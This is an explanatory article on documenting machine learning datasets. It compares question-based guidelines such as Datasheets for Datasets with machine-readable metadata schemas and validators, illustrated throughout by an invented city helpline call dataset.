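# Dataset documentation for machine learning: guidelines, metadata schemas and automated checking

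## What dataset documentation is for and what a machine can check in it

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as images, sentences or sound recordings, that developers use to train or test a model. Dataset documentation is any account of what the dataset contains, how people made it, what others may do with it and where it falls short. Some documentation is prose, such as a paper, a web page or answers to a list of questions. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) provides one such list, modelled on the data sheets of the electronics industry. Some documentation is in structured files with labelled fields that software can read. One format for these files is Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, which reports that about 700,000 datasets now have Croissant files (MLCommons, 2026).

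Documentation matters because the data alone leave many questions unanswered. For example, nobody can tell from a folder of recordings whether the speakers agreed to be recorded, or why the folder contains these conversations and not others.

In this invented example, a city runs a telephone helpline and publishes a dataset of 12,000 recorded calls. The recordings are in one archive, `audio.tar`. A table, `calls.csv`, has the columns `call_id`, `language`, `duration_s` (length in seconds) and `topic`. The city recorded the calls from January to June 2025, and 40 annotators labelled their topics. It sets aside 10,000 calls for training and 2,000 for testing. The licence is CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the material if they credit the source. According to the city, 8% of callers speak a second language.

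### Who reads it, and to decide what

A dataset's creators are the first to use its documentation. Gebru and colleagues want them to read the questions about content and collection before they collect any data, while the answers can still change the plan. A helpline manager who reads a question about consent in December 2024 can decide to play callers a notice, but by July 2025 it is too late to do so. This is also why Gebru and colleagues insist that the process of creating a datasheet "is not intended to be automated". A program that fills in the answers afterwards saves work without prompting anyone to think about the questions.

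A reuser has to decide whether the data suit a task. Benjelloun and Mattson (2024), in *Croissant*, observe that practitioners often spend a lot of time working out what a dataset contains and how its files fit together. Good documentation reduces that work, but it can also mislead someone whose task concerns only part of the data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a multilingual collection whose documentation it calls otherwise exemplary. Agreement on the labels in the Kenyan portion was 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Readers could not see this because the documentation described the collection as a whole. A company that wants to sort calls from the helpline's second-language speakers would face the same problem if the city published one overall figure for label quality.

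NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, gives its 2026 reviewers an automated report on each dataset's Croissant metadata file. The report covers technical matters, such as whether the links work and the required fields are present. In its guidelines, NeurIPS instructs reviewers to flag empty or placeholder text, which can lead to rejection without a full review, and to judge for themselves whether the authors have described limitations and biases adequately. A reviewer who is unsure whether the data collection respected consent should refer the paper to ethics reviewers.

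A regulator may have to decide whether a company has shown enough about its training data to put a medical product on the market. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical imaging, scored four well-known imaging datasets on provenance, meaning where data came from and what people did to them. The datasets averaged 0.4 points out of 5. The scorers had a standard to promote, but the score reflects a simple finding that three of the four datasets included no provenance for individual annotations.

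Two of the readers are programs. A search engine has to select which pages to show as datasets, and it needs little information to do so. Google's *Dataset (Dataset, DataCatalog, DataDownload) structured data* requires a name and a description of 50 to 5,000 characters, and only recommends a licence and a creator. A software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, needs more information because it has to choose data and then load them.

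Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026), in *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, tested how much structured descriptions help with that choice. They gave the same 58 queries to two agents that ran on the same model. One agent searched the open web, and the other searched an index of 90 million structured dataset descriptions. A result counted as a success only if it was highly relevant, offered data in a machine-readable form and sat on a dataset page with a proper metadata record. The index agent succeeded with 46.4% of its results and the web agent with 28.0%, but the index agent answered only 40 of the queries, while the web agent answered 56. Part of the gap in success rates comes from the scoring, because the index contains only pages with metadata. Both agents scored about 60% on relevance alone. A more meaningful difference is that 71.4% of the index agent's results led to machine-readable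 data, compared with 48.7% of the web agent's.

### Fields, schemas and validators

US federal law (*44 U.S.C. § 3502*, 2018) defines metadata as "structural or descriptive information about data" and lists format, source, rights and provenance among its examples. In the helpline dataset, the number 214 in the `duration_s` column is data, and the statement that the column gives lengths in seconds is metadata.

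A metadata record is a structured file that describes one dataset. Each field in it has a name, such as "license", and a value. A schema formally defines which fields a record may or must have and what values they can take. *Understanding JSON Schema* (Droettboom, 2023) illustrates the need for a schema with two ways of writing George Washington's birthday, "February 22, 1732" and "1732-02-22". People understand both, but a program needs the format specified in advance. For some fields, a schema also prescribes a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of permitted values. A validator is a program that tests a record against a schema, and sometimes against the data files.

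Metadata are machine-readable if software can find each field and its value. They are machine-checkable against a requirement if software can also decide whether they meet it. Suppose the helpline's record has a field labelled "consent" with the value "all callers consented". Software can find, copy and index that sentence, and reject any record that lacks it, but software cannot confirm that the callers consented. If the city replaced the sentence with a field that takes only "true" or "false", a validator could enforce the format, but "true" would still be only the city's claim. Gebru and colleagues instead ask dataset makers to reproduce the exact language to which people consented, which is harder for a program to process but far more useful to a lawyer.

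A machine can check some questions about consent. Version 1.1 of Croissant lets a publisher tag a dataset with standard categories of permitted use, such as "Non-Commercial Use", and MLCommons expects agents to compare a proposed use with the tags automatically. An agent could reliably turn away a company whose plans conflict with the tag, but the comparison cannot show whether the tag matches what the callers agreed to.

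Machine-readable metadata can often be wrong. Google uses a classifier to screen web pages with dataset markup before adding them to its dataset index, and Chen and colleagues report that this step removes roughly 80% of the pages because their markup is invalid or misused.

### Five levels of checking

A useful way to rank checks is by how far the checker has to look. Statistical offices already rank checks on their figures this way. *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025) describes a European scheme that runs from level 0, which checks the format of a single file, to level 5, which checks consistency with data that other organisations hold. For dataset documentation, five levels are enough: syntax, schema, cross-reference, file and outside.

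A syntax check tests only whether the record parses. Croissant records use JSON, a text notation of braces, quotation marks and commas, and one missing comma makes a parser reject the whole file. Even the introductory example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lacks a comma before the word "references", so it would fail as printed.

At the schema level, the validator checks that a record has the right fields and that they hold the right kinds of value. It would reject a helpline record with no licence, or one that gave its publication date as "last summer", but it would accept a wrong date in the right format. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in Croissant records from dataset papers, and fewer than 1% of the extractions violated the schema. But when human annotators compared one model's values with the papers, 16.6% of their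 ratings marked the value as partly or wholly incorrect.

Cross-reference checks compare parts of the record with one another. Suppose the helpline's record says that the `topic` column comes from a file with the identifier `call.csv`, but the only table it defines is `calls.csv`. Each entry is valid by itself, so the error shows up only when the two are compared. Schema languages handle such relationships poorly. Droettboom notes that JSON Schema cannot express some constraints between elements, so a complex format will probably need further validation in an ordinary programming language.

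File checks take time and require access to the data. The usual tool is a checksum, a short string computed from a file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If the record gives a checksum for `audio.tar`, a validator can download the archive, recompute the checksum and compare the two. NeurIPS offers authors a validator that tries to load their dataset, but acknowledges that this may not be possible for every dataset.

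The outside level covers what depends on the world beyond the files. To check whether all callers consented, someone would have to examine the notice the city played, find out when it was in use, and perhaps speak to callers. Software can help by comparing independent records. In the European scheme, for instance, statisticians compare country A's declared exports to country B with B's declared imports from A. A match makes an error less likely, though both records can contain the same mistake.

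### Six statements about the helpline

The table sorts six statements by the level at which a checker could settle them.

| Statement | Level | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The record declares a recognised licence, CC BY 4.0 | Schema | A validator finds the value in a list of known licences |
| The training and test calls add up to the declared total | Cross-reference | A program adds 10,000 and 2,000 and compares the sum with 12,000 |
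| `calls.csv` has 12,000 rows and the four named columns | File | A program opens the table and counts |
| The city recorded the calls from January to June 2025 | Outside | Someone consults the telephone system's logs |
| Forty annotators labelled the topics | Outside | Someone consults work or payment records |
| 8% of callers speak a second language | Outside | Someone surveys the callers |

Every statement goes beyond the syntax level, because a syntax check tests only the record, not the dataset. For the licence entry, a validator can confirm that the city named a real licence, but not that the city had the right to grant it.

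A dataset's maker can make some statements easier to check by publishing more information. If `calls.csv` had a column identifying each annotator by number, a program could check that the column contains 40 different numbers, but it could not confirm that they stand for 40 people.

The figure for second-language speakers is harder to check. A program can count the values in the `language` column, and if 960 of the 12,000 rows named a language other than the city's main one, that would be 8%. But the column describes calls, while the city's statement is about callers. One person may call ten times, and a bilingual resident who always uses the main language would not show up as a second-language speaker. Software can check the statement "960 calls are in another language", which may be more useful than the city's figure for training a speech recogniser but is a poor substitute for anyone who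 wants to know whom the helpline serves.

Short fields can also be hard to fill in consistently. Arda and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed on values in Croissant records, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would give. Agreement was almost perfect (0.96) on whether a dataset is "live", meaning its contents keep changing, and much lower (0.46) on descriptions of preprocessing. The lowest score they highlight, −0.09, was for "publisher", a field that usually holds a single name. Annotators could not settle whether it meant the platform that hosts the data, the venue that published the paper or the institution where the authors work. A schema has to define such a field before a validator can check whether its value is correct.

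Hosting platforms can already infer much of the structural metadata, such as file formats and columns, from the files. The context is still mostly in prose, and there is a lot of it. Of the 30 Croissant fields that Arda and colleagues study, 20 are "responsible AI" fields, which cover topics such as collection, annotation, biases and limitations. How much of what a reader needs to know about a dataset can people put into a form that software can check, and how much of the meaning is kept?

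## Deciding what to record with question-based guidelines

Before a dataset's makers can fill in any fields, they have to decide what their documentation should cover. Researchers have published several guidelines for this, each a list of questions or topics that the makers address in their own words. The lists overlap a good deal, and most of the differences depend on whether the writers were thinking of the people in the data, the people who label the data, or the people who will read the documentation.

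### Datasheets for Datasets

Gebru and colleagues wrote the best-known list, with 50 questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each group also ends with "Any other comments?", which brings the total to the 57 that Arda and colleagues report. The table shows one question from each group with an invented answer for the helpline.

| Group | Question | The city's answer |
|---|---|---|
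| Motivation | "For what purpose was the dataset created?" | To train software that routes calls to the right department |
| Composition | "Is any information missing from individual instances?" | Yes: 310 calls have no topic because the line dropped within seconds |
| Collection process | "Were the individuals in question notified about the data collection?" | Yes, a recorded notice told them, but only in the city's main language |
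| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators also save the "raw" data? | Yes: the public files have bleeps over names and addresses, and the city keeps the originals |
| Uses | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | Identifying callers by their voices |
| Distribution | Have third parties imposed restrictions on the data? | A music publisher owns the hold music in some recordings |
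| Maintenance | Are there limits on how long anyone may keep the data? | The notice promised deletion after two years |

Two of these answers conflict with the CC BY 4.0 licence in the helpline's record. The city has no right to license the hold music, and it cannot keep its promise to delete the calls once other people have copies they are free to share.

Gebru and colleagues spent roughly two years revising the questions, partly by testing them on two existing datasets and with product teams at two US technology companies. After working with the teams, they reworded questions that invited a plain yes or no. They also split up a separate section on law and ethics and placed its questions at the relevant stages of the work, where teams were more likely to answer them. After lawyers reviewed the draft, they replaced questions about compliance with regulations with questions about facts. An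 engineer at the city can report what the notice said without judging whether it satisfied data protection law.

The list is only a starting point. Gebru and colleagues tell creators to skip questions that do not apply and to answer as many of the others as they can. Their sample datasheet covers a film review dataset that other researchers had compiled, and they answered some of the questions with "unknown".

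### Guidelines for language, labelling and quick reading

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for datasets used in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text and speech. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues explain that a data statement covers details such as the speakers' demographics and the language variety, so that readers can judge how far results will generalise. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) adds that Bender and Friedman also stress the role and background of the annotators.

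For the helpline, a data statement would prompt the city to record where the Spanish-speaking callers grew up, which the datasheet questions do not ask about directly. The `language` column might contain only the word "Spanish" for callers from both Madrid and Guatemala, and a speech recogniser trained on one group may do badly on the other. The data statement would also prompt the city to say whether the people who labelled the Spanish calls spoke Spanish.

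The Dataset Nutrition Label, named after food labels, is for data scientists who need to find a dataset quickly. Heger and colleagues describe it as a summary of a dataset's "ingredients", including its provenance and any unusual characteristics. The second version lists intended uses first, with alerts about licence restrictions and possible harms. Some of its questions come from the datasheet list, so it mostly improves the presentation. A developer looking for audio to train a voice assistant would see an alert about identifiable callers before downloading the helpline data, instead of having to find this information among dozens of answers.

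Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, also aim for short summaries, but they want the cards for different datasets to be comparable. Over two years they worked with 12 teams at a large technology company on 22 cards, and merged the recurring questions into a template with 31 topics. They write for "agents", people who decide whether and how to use a dataset, including reviewers who will never open the data. They think people who only use a product built on the data need a different explanation, so the helpline's card would not be written for its callers.

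Readers in their studies considered "known unknowns" as important as known facts. Suppose the helpline's documentation gives no figures on callers' ages. A good data card would make clear whether the city never asked callers their age or is withholding the figures, because someone reusing the data can request withheld figures but would have to collect missing ones.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on annotation by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform. The framework covers five stages: formulating the task, selecting annotators, choosing a platform, analysing the labels, and releasing and maintaining the dataset. Its main premise is that annotators are not interchangeable. The paper cites a study of Twitter images posted by gang-involved young people in Chicago, which annotators with ties to the community labelled very differently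 from trained graduate students of social work. Similarly, someone who lives in the helpline's city will recognise the local nickname for the benefits office, while an annotator abroad may file the call under "other".

Díaz and colleagues also discuss how crowdwork affects workers. Some crowdworkers have had to transcribe conversations about child trafficking, and workers often cannot tell in advance that a job contains such material. A datasheet for the helpline would record whether some calls are distressing to hear and how the city paid the people who collected them. CrowdWorkSheets would lead the city to consider who chose the 40 annotators, what terms the platform offered them and what happened to the labels they disagreed on.

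In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) proposes adding four questions to the datasheet, about whether a dataset's purpose makes it a likely target for attack, whether its creators took protective measures, whether anyone has attacked it successfully before, and whether it will receive security updates. She acknowledges that honest answers could help attackers, and that the person completing the datasheet may not know the answers. The second problem looks serious. In a study she cites, almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common types of attack the interviewers mentioned.

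*Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes documentation for Wikipedia statistics to which the publishers had added random noise to protect individuals' privacy. The documentation keeps several of the datasheet categories and adds sections on how the noise works and how it affects accuracy. The experts who reviewed the drafts disagreed about how much technical detail readers would want.

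### The argument for free text

Writing this documentation takes time, and software could do some of it. Gebru and colleagues object that automated documentation would "run counter to our objective of encouraging dataset creators to carefully reflect". For the same reason, they want creators to read the questions before collecting any data.

The form of the answer matters because a creator can tick "yes" without thinking when asked whether people were notified, but has to find the notice to reproduce its wording. Automation also has limits. Heger and colleagues point out that many datasheet questions ask for information that no program can extract from the data, such as which tasks the dataset should not be used for.

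This argument depends on dataset creators thinking harder when they have to write and knowing enough to answer the questions, and on readers using the documentation. Studies of practitioners give mixed support to each of these assumptions.

### How practitioners answer

Heger and colleagues tested something close to the first assumption in the summer of 2020. Two of them, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, co-authored *Datasheets for Datasets*, so they had no reason to want the questions to fail. The team interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, then gave them the full list of questions in a 15-page Word document. The team asked them to answer the questions for a dataset they had worked with recently, and then interviewed them again.

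Of the 11 datasheets analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. Most participants answered the opening part of a question and ignored the request to elaborate, even though the questions had been reworded to prevent this. Many wrote only "Yes" when asked whether, and how, the company would keep supporting older versions of a dataset. Five gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the data. Participants who did not know an answer often left it blank, and only one person asked a colleague for help. Participants cared about whether they had permission to use a dataset but gave little thought to whether they should use it. The interviewers had to prompt them, some more than once, before they saw how the questions related to fairness or harm.

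This result counts against the idea that an empty text box makes people reflect, but it is weaker evidence against datasheets as Gebru and colleagues designed them. The study left out the guidance on when to answer each question, did not adapt the questions to anyone's work, and used datasets that already existed. Ten participants also chose data that arrive continuously, which the questions fit badly. One asked how to state the collection period when collection had begun with the founding of the company. The study did not test the most important claim, that reading the questions early changes the dataset. A few participants did find the exercise thought-provoking, and one said it made them think about other datasets too.

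Data cards have had more encouraging results. Pushkarna and colleagues report that teams making the cards began to ask why so many values in a dataset were unknown, and noticed that they needed to agree on what the labelling terms meant. But these teams filled in a structured template with researchers on hand to help, which suggests that good prompts and other people's questions matter more for reflection than free text does.

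The assumption that creators know the answers is also doubtful. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues worked for two and a half years with two companies that collect and label data for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They held 33 interviews and five design workshops with workers, managers and clients.

In one workshop, clients from a Nordic university played the part of the labellers who annotated their harbour videos, and wrote down what a labeller would need to know. Their questions covered categories, borderline cases and precision. The actual labellers, who were in Syria, then added what the clients had missed. They wanted information about their pay, possible harm to the people in the data, and violent or upsetting material that could affect their own mental health. Workers at both companies asked for documentation to cover how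 difficult a task is, what product the data will train and how the instructions have changed.

Some of this information would help people who reuse the dataset as well as the workers. If the city changed its definition of the topic "housing" in March, the annotators will know that labels from before and after the change do not match, but the person writing the datasheet may not. Such information was hard to get even inside the companies, because managers passed on only what clients allowed, and the Sofia company had drafted its documentation forms in English, which most of the Syrian workers did not speak.

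The workers were not keen on writing essays either. They preferred to enter information through checklists or multiple-choice questions, and wanted pictures and short videos when they had to read it. Pushkarna and colleagues, however, warn against transparency standards that turn into checklists. Each position suits the people concerned. The Sofia company pays by the piece, so its workers could lose income by writing long answers, while the product teams behind the data cards were on the payroll. The evidence on the workers' views is limited, because companies influenced whom the researchers could speak to, and the one in Buenos Aires declined a session without managers.

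### How readers use the answers

The best evidence for datasheets comes from studying the people who read them. Heger and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Karen Boyd (2021) gave data scientists and engineers a dataset and a hypothetical use for it, and asked them to think aloud. Participants who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often. But Boyd wrote that datasheet for the study, and the one-line answers that Heger and colleagues collected would be unlikely to have the same effect.

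Outside experiments, documentation often disappoints its readers. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Pushkarna and colleagues asked 30 experts for examples of exemplary documentation and got none, though the experts quickly thought of bad ones. Many people also prefer to ask someone who knows the data. A participant in a study by Heger and colleagues complained that coworkers glance at the team's wiki page and then book a meeting. Asking works within a company while the person who knows the data stays there, but a stranger who downloads the helpline data has only the documentation.

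### The reply: search, comparison and enforcement

Critics of free text also make a simpler complaint: people can do little with a thousand datasheets except read them. Several of Heger and colleagues' participants wanted to be able to search, and one wanted drop-down menus so that the company could add up the answers. A researcher looking for speech datasets whose speakers received a notice in their own language cannot filter for them if each creator describes the notice differently. Language models have weakened this objection because they can now extract such facts from prose, though with the error rates that Arda and colleagues found.

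Even good datasheets are hard to compare. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) looked for high-quality examples and analysed ten, sentence by sentence, for information that would help an engineer specify a system. On average, 88% of the sentences contained such information, but the datasheets ranged from 67 to 206 sentences, repeated information, and mixed broad claims with small technical details. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* criticises datasheets for lacking a scoring scheme, which leaves reviewers with no consistent way to rank datasets. It also finds that many authors treat questions about annotators superficially.

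The main weakness of free text is that standards for it are hard to enforce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit to their registry. Software can easily apply that rule by checking that the file exists, but a datasheet full of one-word answers would pass.

Putting documentation into a structured format can lose meaning, and Peng and colleagues measured how much. They rewrote the relevant sentences from datasheets in three templates that engineers use for software requirements. The strictest, EARS, expresses every requirement with "shall", so it could not preserve the doubt when the creators of an image dataset wrote that it was "believed to be more representative". EARS captured between 48% and 76% of the relevant sentences, depending on the datasheet. Volere, which has places for risks,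 dependencies and open issues, captured all of them, but its categories were crude. For example, a limit on the sources of training data and a limit on evaluation metrics were both classed as a "solution constraint". These templates are not metadata schemas, but the same trade-off is likely to arise in a schema, where how much meaning is kept depends on whether the designers made room for doubts and limitations.

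Free text also goes out of date. *Symphony* (2022) notes that such documents are not connected to the data, so someone has to update them by hand. Gebru and colleagues concede that their questions may cause problems for datasets that change often.

Much of a datasheet, though, doesn't require a choice between automation and reflection. A program can keep a current count of the helpline's calls, while a person judges whether callers understood the notice. Heger and colleagues similarly recommend automating simple tasks and leaving judgements to people. They also suggest follow-up prompts, so that if a creator reports that a dataset identifies demographic groups, for example, the form could ask whether a model might work less well for some of them. This seems more promising than a longer list of questions. Croissant's designers have since moved further towards structured documentation, with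 RAI fields that draw on datasheets, data statements, data cards and CrowdWorkSheets.

### Choosing the questions

Participants in Heger and colleagues' study found even one list of questions too long, so nobody should answer every question from every guideline. The city could put together a shorter list as follows.

1. Before collecting anything, name the readers and what each has to decide. Creators of internal datasets mostly saw no use for the questions on distribution and maintenance, while the two who planned to publish their data valued those on maintenance. The city will publish, so it keeps both groups.

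2. Start from the 50 datasheet questions and remove those that cannot apply. Data that have nothing to do with people allow the removal of only nine. Gebru and colleagues advise a broad reading here, under which any text that people wrote relates to people.

3. Add questions for the type of data. Speech and text call for those in data statements, and labels that depend on judgement call for CrowdWorkSheets. For data scraped from websites, *PRITES* (2025) offers a framework that combines narrative, code and structured metadata. If the data or the labelling instructions keep changing, a dated log of changes is worth more than a single description.

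4. Add questions for what could go wrong. Helpline callers may be recognisable by their voices, and some calls may upset annotators. If someone might profit from tampering with the data, Appel's security questions belong on the list, but the city should decide which of the answers to publish.

5. Give each question to someone who can answer it, with a date. The helpline manager deals with the notice before recording starts in January 2025. The annotators get a short checklist after their first week, while the instructions can still change. A lawyer looks into the hold music before release.

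6. Decide on the form of each answer. Fixed choices suit facts that people will want to search or count, and free text suits reasons and doubts. Either way, "unknown", "withheld" and "not applicable" should be separate answers, because a blank could mean any of them. For the notice, the city would pick the languages from a list and then reproduce the wording in full.

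## Turning questions into typed fields and choosing a schema

The city now knows which answers should be fixed choices and which should be free text. To store these answers in a metadata record, someone has to give each field a type, such as a date or a yes/no value, which limits what the city can enter. The record below holds the helpline's answers to five datasheet questions, each in a field of a different type. The field names are invented, but most resemble fields in existing schemas.

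```yaml
is_updated: false
collection_period:
  start_date: 2025-01-01
  end_date: 2025-06-30
labelling_team: external
relies_on:
  - id: department-directory
    kind: document
  - id: hold-music
    kind: recording
effects_on_future_use: >
  We removed calls from people who objected to the notice.
  They may have had more sensitive problems than other
  callers, but we did not keep count.
```

### What each type keeps and loses

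The datasheet question about updates covers corrections and deletions as well as new data. The city answers that it will add no calls, will correct topic labels as long as it has an analyst to do so, and has promised callers to delete the recordings after two years. The boolean field `is_updated` accepts only "true" or "false", and the city enters "false". A program can now find datasets marked as fixed, which helps a researcher who wants to repeat a test in 2028, but by then this dataset's labels may have changed and its recordings should be gone. Entering "true" would also mislead people, because they would expect new calls. *Open Datasheets*, a Microsoft framework (Cintron Roman, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023), places a yes/no "Is Updated" entry beside entries for the schedule, the method, the versions and the people responsible, so the city could explain its answer in those entries.

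The question about the collection period becomes a start date and an end date. A program can then find datasets collected after a particular event, calculate that the helpline's collection lasted 181 days, and reject an end date that comes before the start. But if the recorder broke down for eleven days in March, the program will still count those days as covered. Date fields can also create false precision, because someone has to enter a day even if no one remembers which day in January recording began.

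The datasheet schema from Bridge2AI, a US consortium that produces biomedical datasets for machine learning, offers a partial remedy. Its *Class* page for the collection period defines a start date, an end date and a free-text field for details, where the city could mention the breakdown. These fields can conflict. In the page's sample values, the end date is 30 November 2026, but the details field lists enrolment as ongoing. A program that reads only the date would now treat the collection as finished.

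Another datasheet question covers who did the work and what they earned. DescribeML, a language for describing datasets, lets creators classify a team as internal, external or crowdsourcing. If an agency supplied 34 of a helpline dataset's annotators and the other six were helpline staff, the nearest value would be "external". Using fixed values lets a program count how many datasets relied on crowdworkers, which would be difficult if every creator described the team in their own words. But the record wouldn't show that six annotators were helpline staff, or what anyone earned.

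The fourth field records whether the dataset relies on anything outside itself. It holds a list of linked objects, each with its own identifier and fields. A program can follow each link, warn the city if the directory disappears, and find other datasets that depend on it. Bridge2AI's *Slot* page for resources goes further and defines each item in its list as a full dataset record. The list doesn't record why a link matters. If annotators used the department directory to define topics until a reorganisation in April and worked from memory afterwards, the directory explains only about half of the labels.

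The last question is whether anything about the data's composition or collection might affect future uses. The city's answer stays as free text, including the reason for the gap and the city's uncertainty about its size. A program can check that the field is not empty and search it for the word "notice", but it cannot decide whether the missing calls rule out a study of debt problems. Replacing the answer with `has_selection_bias: true` would make it searchable but nearly useless, because almost every dataset could have the same value.

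A schema can place a text field beside each typed field to keep most of the information that the typed fields lose. The text fields make the record longer, and they only help if people fill them in and readers look at them. Three groups have built schemas from the datasheet questions and dealt with this problem in different ways.

### Adding datasheet questions to an existing format

Cintron Roman and colleagues started from Data Package, an established JSON format for describing data files, and added fields for the subjects that datasheets cover. The project's code page, Microsoft's *Open Datasheets* (2023), lists 13 top-level properties. Nine hold basic facts such as the title, licences and files. The other four are privacy, security, procedures and use.

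Publishers fill in the record through a web form, without writing JSON. The form reads common file types and extracts column names, data types, sample values and file sizes. For the helpline, it would find the four columns of `calls.csv` by itself and leave the manager to describe the notice.

Many entries combine a label with an explanation. A publisher can list a type of sensitive content, such as political opinions, and describe what the dataset contains of that type. A consent entry has a title, a description and a path to the consent form. This suits the helpline because software can find the form and a lawyer can read the exact wording of its notice.

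Cintron Roman and colleagues tried an early version of the form on three datasets. Publishers struggled to see why this documentation mattered, to decide how much information was enough, and to navigate the form without help. The team then added examples and definitions, and automatically filled in more of the form. They do not report whether the answers improved, so it is unclear whether the form prevents the one-word answers that Heger and colleagues collected.

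They also suggest that organisations use software to screen datasets by their records, discarding some and passing others on for human review. But if a filter discards every dataset that lists political opinions, a publisher could get past it by leaving the list empty, while one who fills it in honestly would be rejected. It would be safer to have a person check any record with empty privacy fields.

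Few people seem to use Open Datasheets. Its GitHub repository had 37 stars in February 2026, and its code was last changed in June 2024. Data Package v2 came out that same month, so Open Datasheets records follow the older version.

### A language whose parts refer to each other

Documenting a dataset with DescribeML is more like programming. *A domain-specific language for describing machine learning datasets* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2022) defines its notation in three parts, which cover general information such as purposes and licences, the structure and statistics of the data, and provenance and social concerns. Users write in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, which suggests permitted values and flags mistakes as they type.

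The main advantage over a flat list of fields is that entries can refer to each other. In the helpline record above, `labelling_team: external` is not tied to any column. If one team had labelled the topics and another the languages, a reader could not tell which team the field describes. In DescribeML, the `topic` column would name a labelling process with its own team and instructions. A social issue can also refer to the columns it concerns, as when a gender balance problem refers to the column "gender" (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2023).

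This works less well when the problem is missing data. The language's designers record that darker skin is poorly represented in their main example, a collection of 33,126 skin images for detecting melanoma. Their description has no column for skin colour, so they attach the issue to the image identifier. The link is valid, but a program can't learn anything about the problem from it.

The same example contains two errors that the 2022 tool could not catch. First, a consistency rule requires the patients' age group to be zero or more, which makes sense only for a number, but age group is a category whose most common value is "40-50". The tool could not yet parse such rules. Second, the description says 12% of the images are malignant, but the dataset's creators counted 584 melanomas, or 1.8%. The designers may have meant the 12% only to show the notation, but it is in the right format, so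 only a check against the data would expose it. The later version can calculate such distributions when an author loads a data file, which is safer than typing them.

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues also described two other datasets, including the film reviews that Gebru and colleagues used for their sample datasheet. The language could represent everything in the existing documentation, but many fields were left empty because the documentation lacked the information. The team had to calculate missing statistics for two of the datasets. The documentation for the film reviews lacked details of how their creators had gathered them, and some important facts were in passages about other topics. This is a good argument for fields, because readers notice an empty field more easily than a detail missing from three pages of prose. The trial is weaker evidence of how easy the language is to use, since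 its designers wrote the descriptions.

Creators could not mark an entry as uncertain, a feature the 2022 paper leaves to future work. For example, the city could write "we think" in a description but not next to "external". The choice of editor also limits who can contribute. Data scientists may like working this way, but the annotators in Miceli and colleagues' study, who wanted checklists and pictures, would probably need someone to enter their answers for them.

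### From 50 questions to more than 270 fields

The most thorough translation of the datasheet list is the Bridge2AI consortium's *Datasheets for Datasets Schema*, which has 272 distinct fields and 76 classes (groups of related fields). It covers the seven original topics and adds ethics, human subjects and data governance. The consortium wrote it in LinkML, a schema language, so software can generate versions of it for several kinds of validator.

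The number of fields grows because one question often has several answers. The question about the collection period needs three fields, and the question about licences needs separate fields for the terms, permitted uses and a contact. A schema can easily end up with more fields than dataset creators are able to fill. The machine-readable datasheet in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (2025) grew from 18 fields to more than 50, and the researchers had trouble finding published datasets with all this information, so they wrote documentation for hypothetical datasets in which every field had a value.

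Bridge2AI responded with a shorter version, the *D4D-Core Schema*, which has about 95 fields. The consortium considers this few enough to fill in by hand and recommends the core as the starting point for new datasheets. Each field has a counterpart in an outside standard. The core also converts without loss to and from RO-Crate, a format for packaging research files with their metadata, while converting from the full schema may drop some fields. The core avoids that loss partly because details that don't fit its fields are never recorded, unless the author puts them in a text field.

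Even the full schema does not replace more specialised formats. *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata* (Caufield, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the four Bridge2AI projects describe their data. One project has more than 16,000 voice recordings from 442 participants and gives each recording its own small metadata file, in a layout adapted from brain imaging. A diabetes project uses separate standards for heart signals, retinal images, wearable sensors and the environment in participants' homes. Caufield and colleagues conclude that a single approach may not capture all the metadata a project needs.

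The helpline could divide its documentation in a similar way. The consent notice and the choice of annotators concern the whole dataset and belong in the datasheet. If the city changed its recording equipment in February, the sampling rate of each call belongs in `calls.csv` or in a separate file for each recording, because a single datasheet field would be wrong for some calls.

### One record, two kinds of reader

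Software can turn a YAML or JSON record into a web page, so people don't have to read the raw file. DescribeML generates pages that also contain schema.org markup for search engines. Open Datasheets displays its records in the same web application that creates them. Bridge2AI's *D4D Examples* offers most of its main datasheets in three forms: a page for general readers, a technical page that follows the schema, and the YAML source.

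For the helpline, a simple template with gaps for the values could produce this text:

> The city collected these calls between 1 January and 30 June 2025, and an external team labelled them. The dataset relies on the department directory and on hold music. The city does not plan to update the dataset. We removed calls from people who objected to the notice. They may have had more sensitive problems than other callers, but we did not keep count.

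The first paragraph comes from the typed fields, and the second is the city's own text. The page and the machine-readable data come from the same record, so they stay consistent, and the city only has to correct the end date once.

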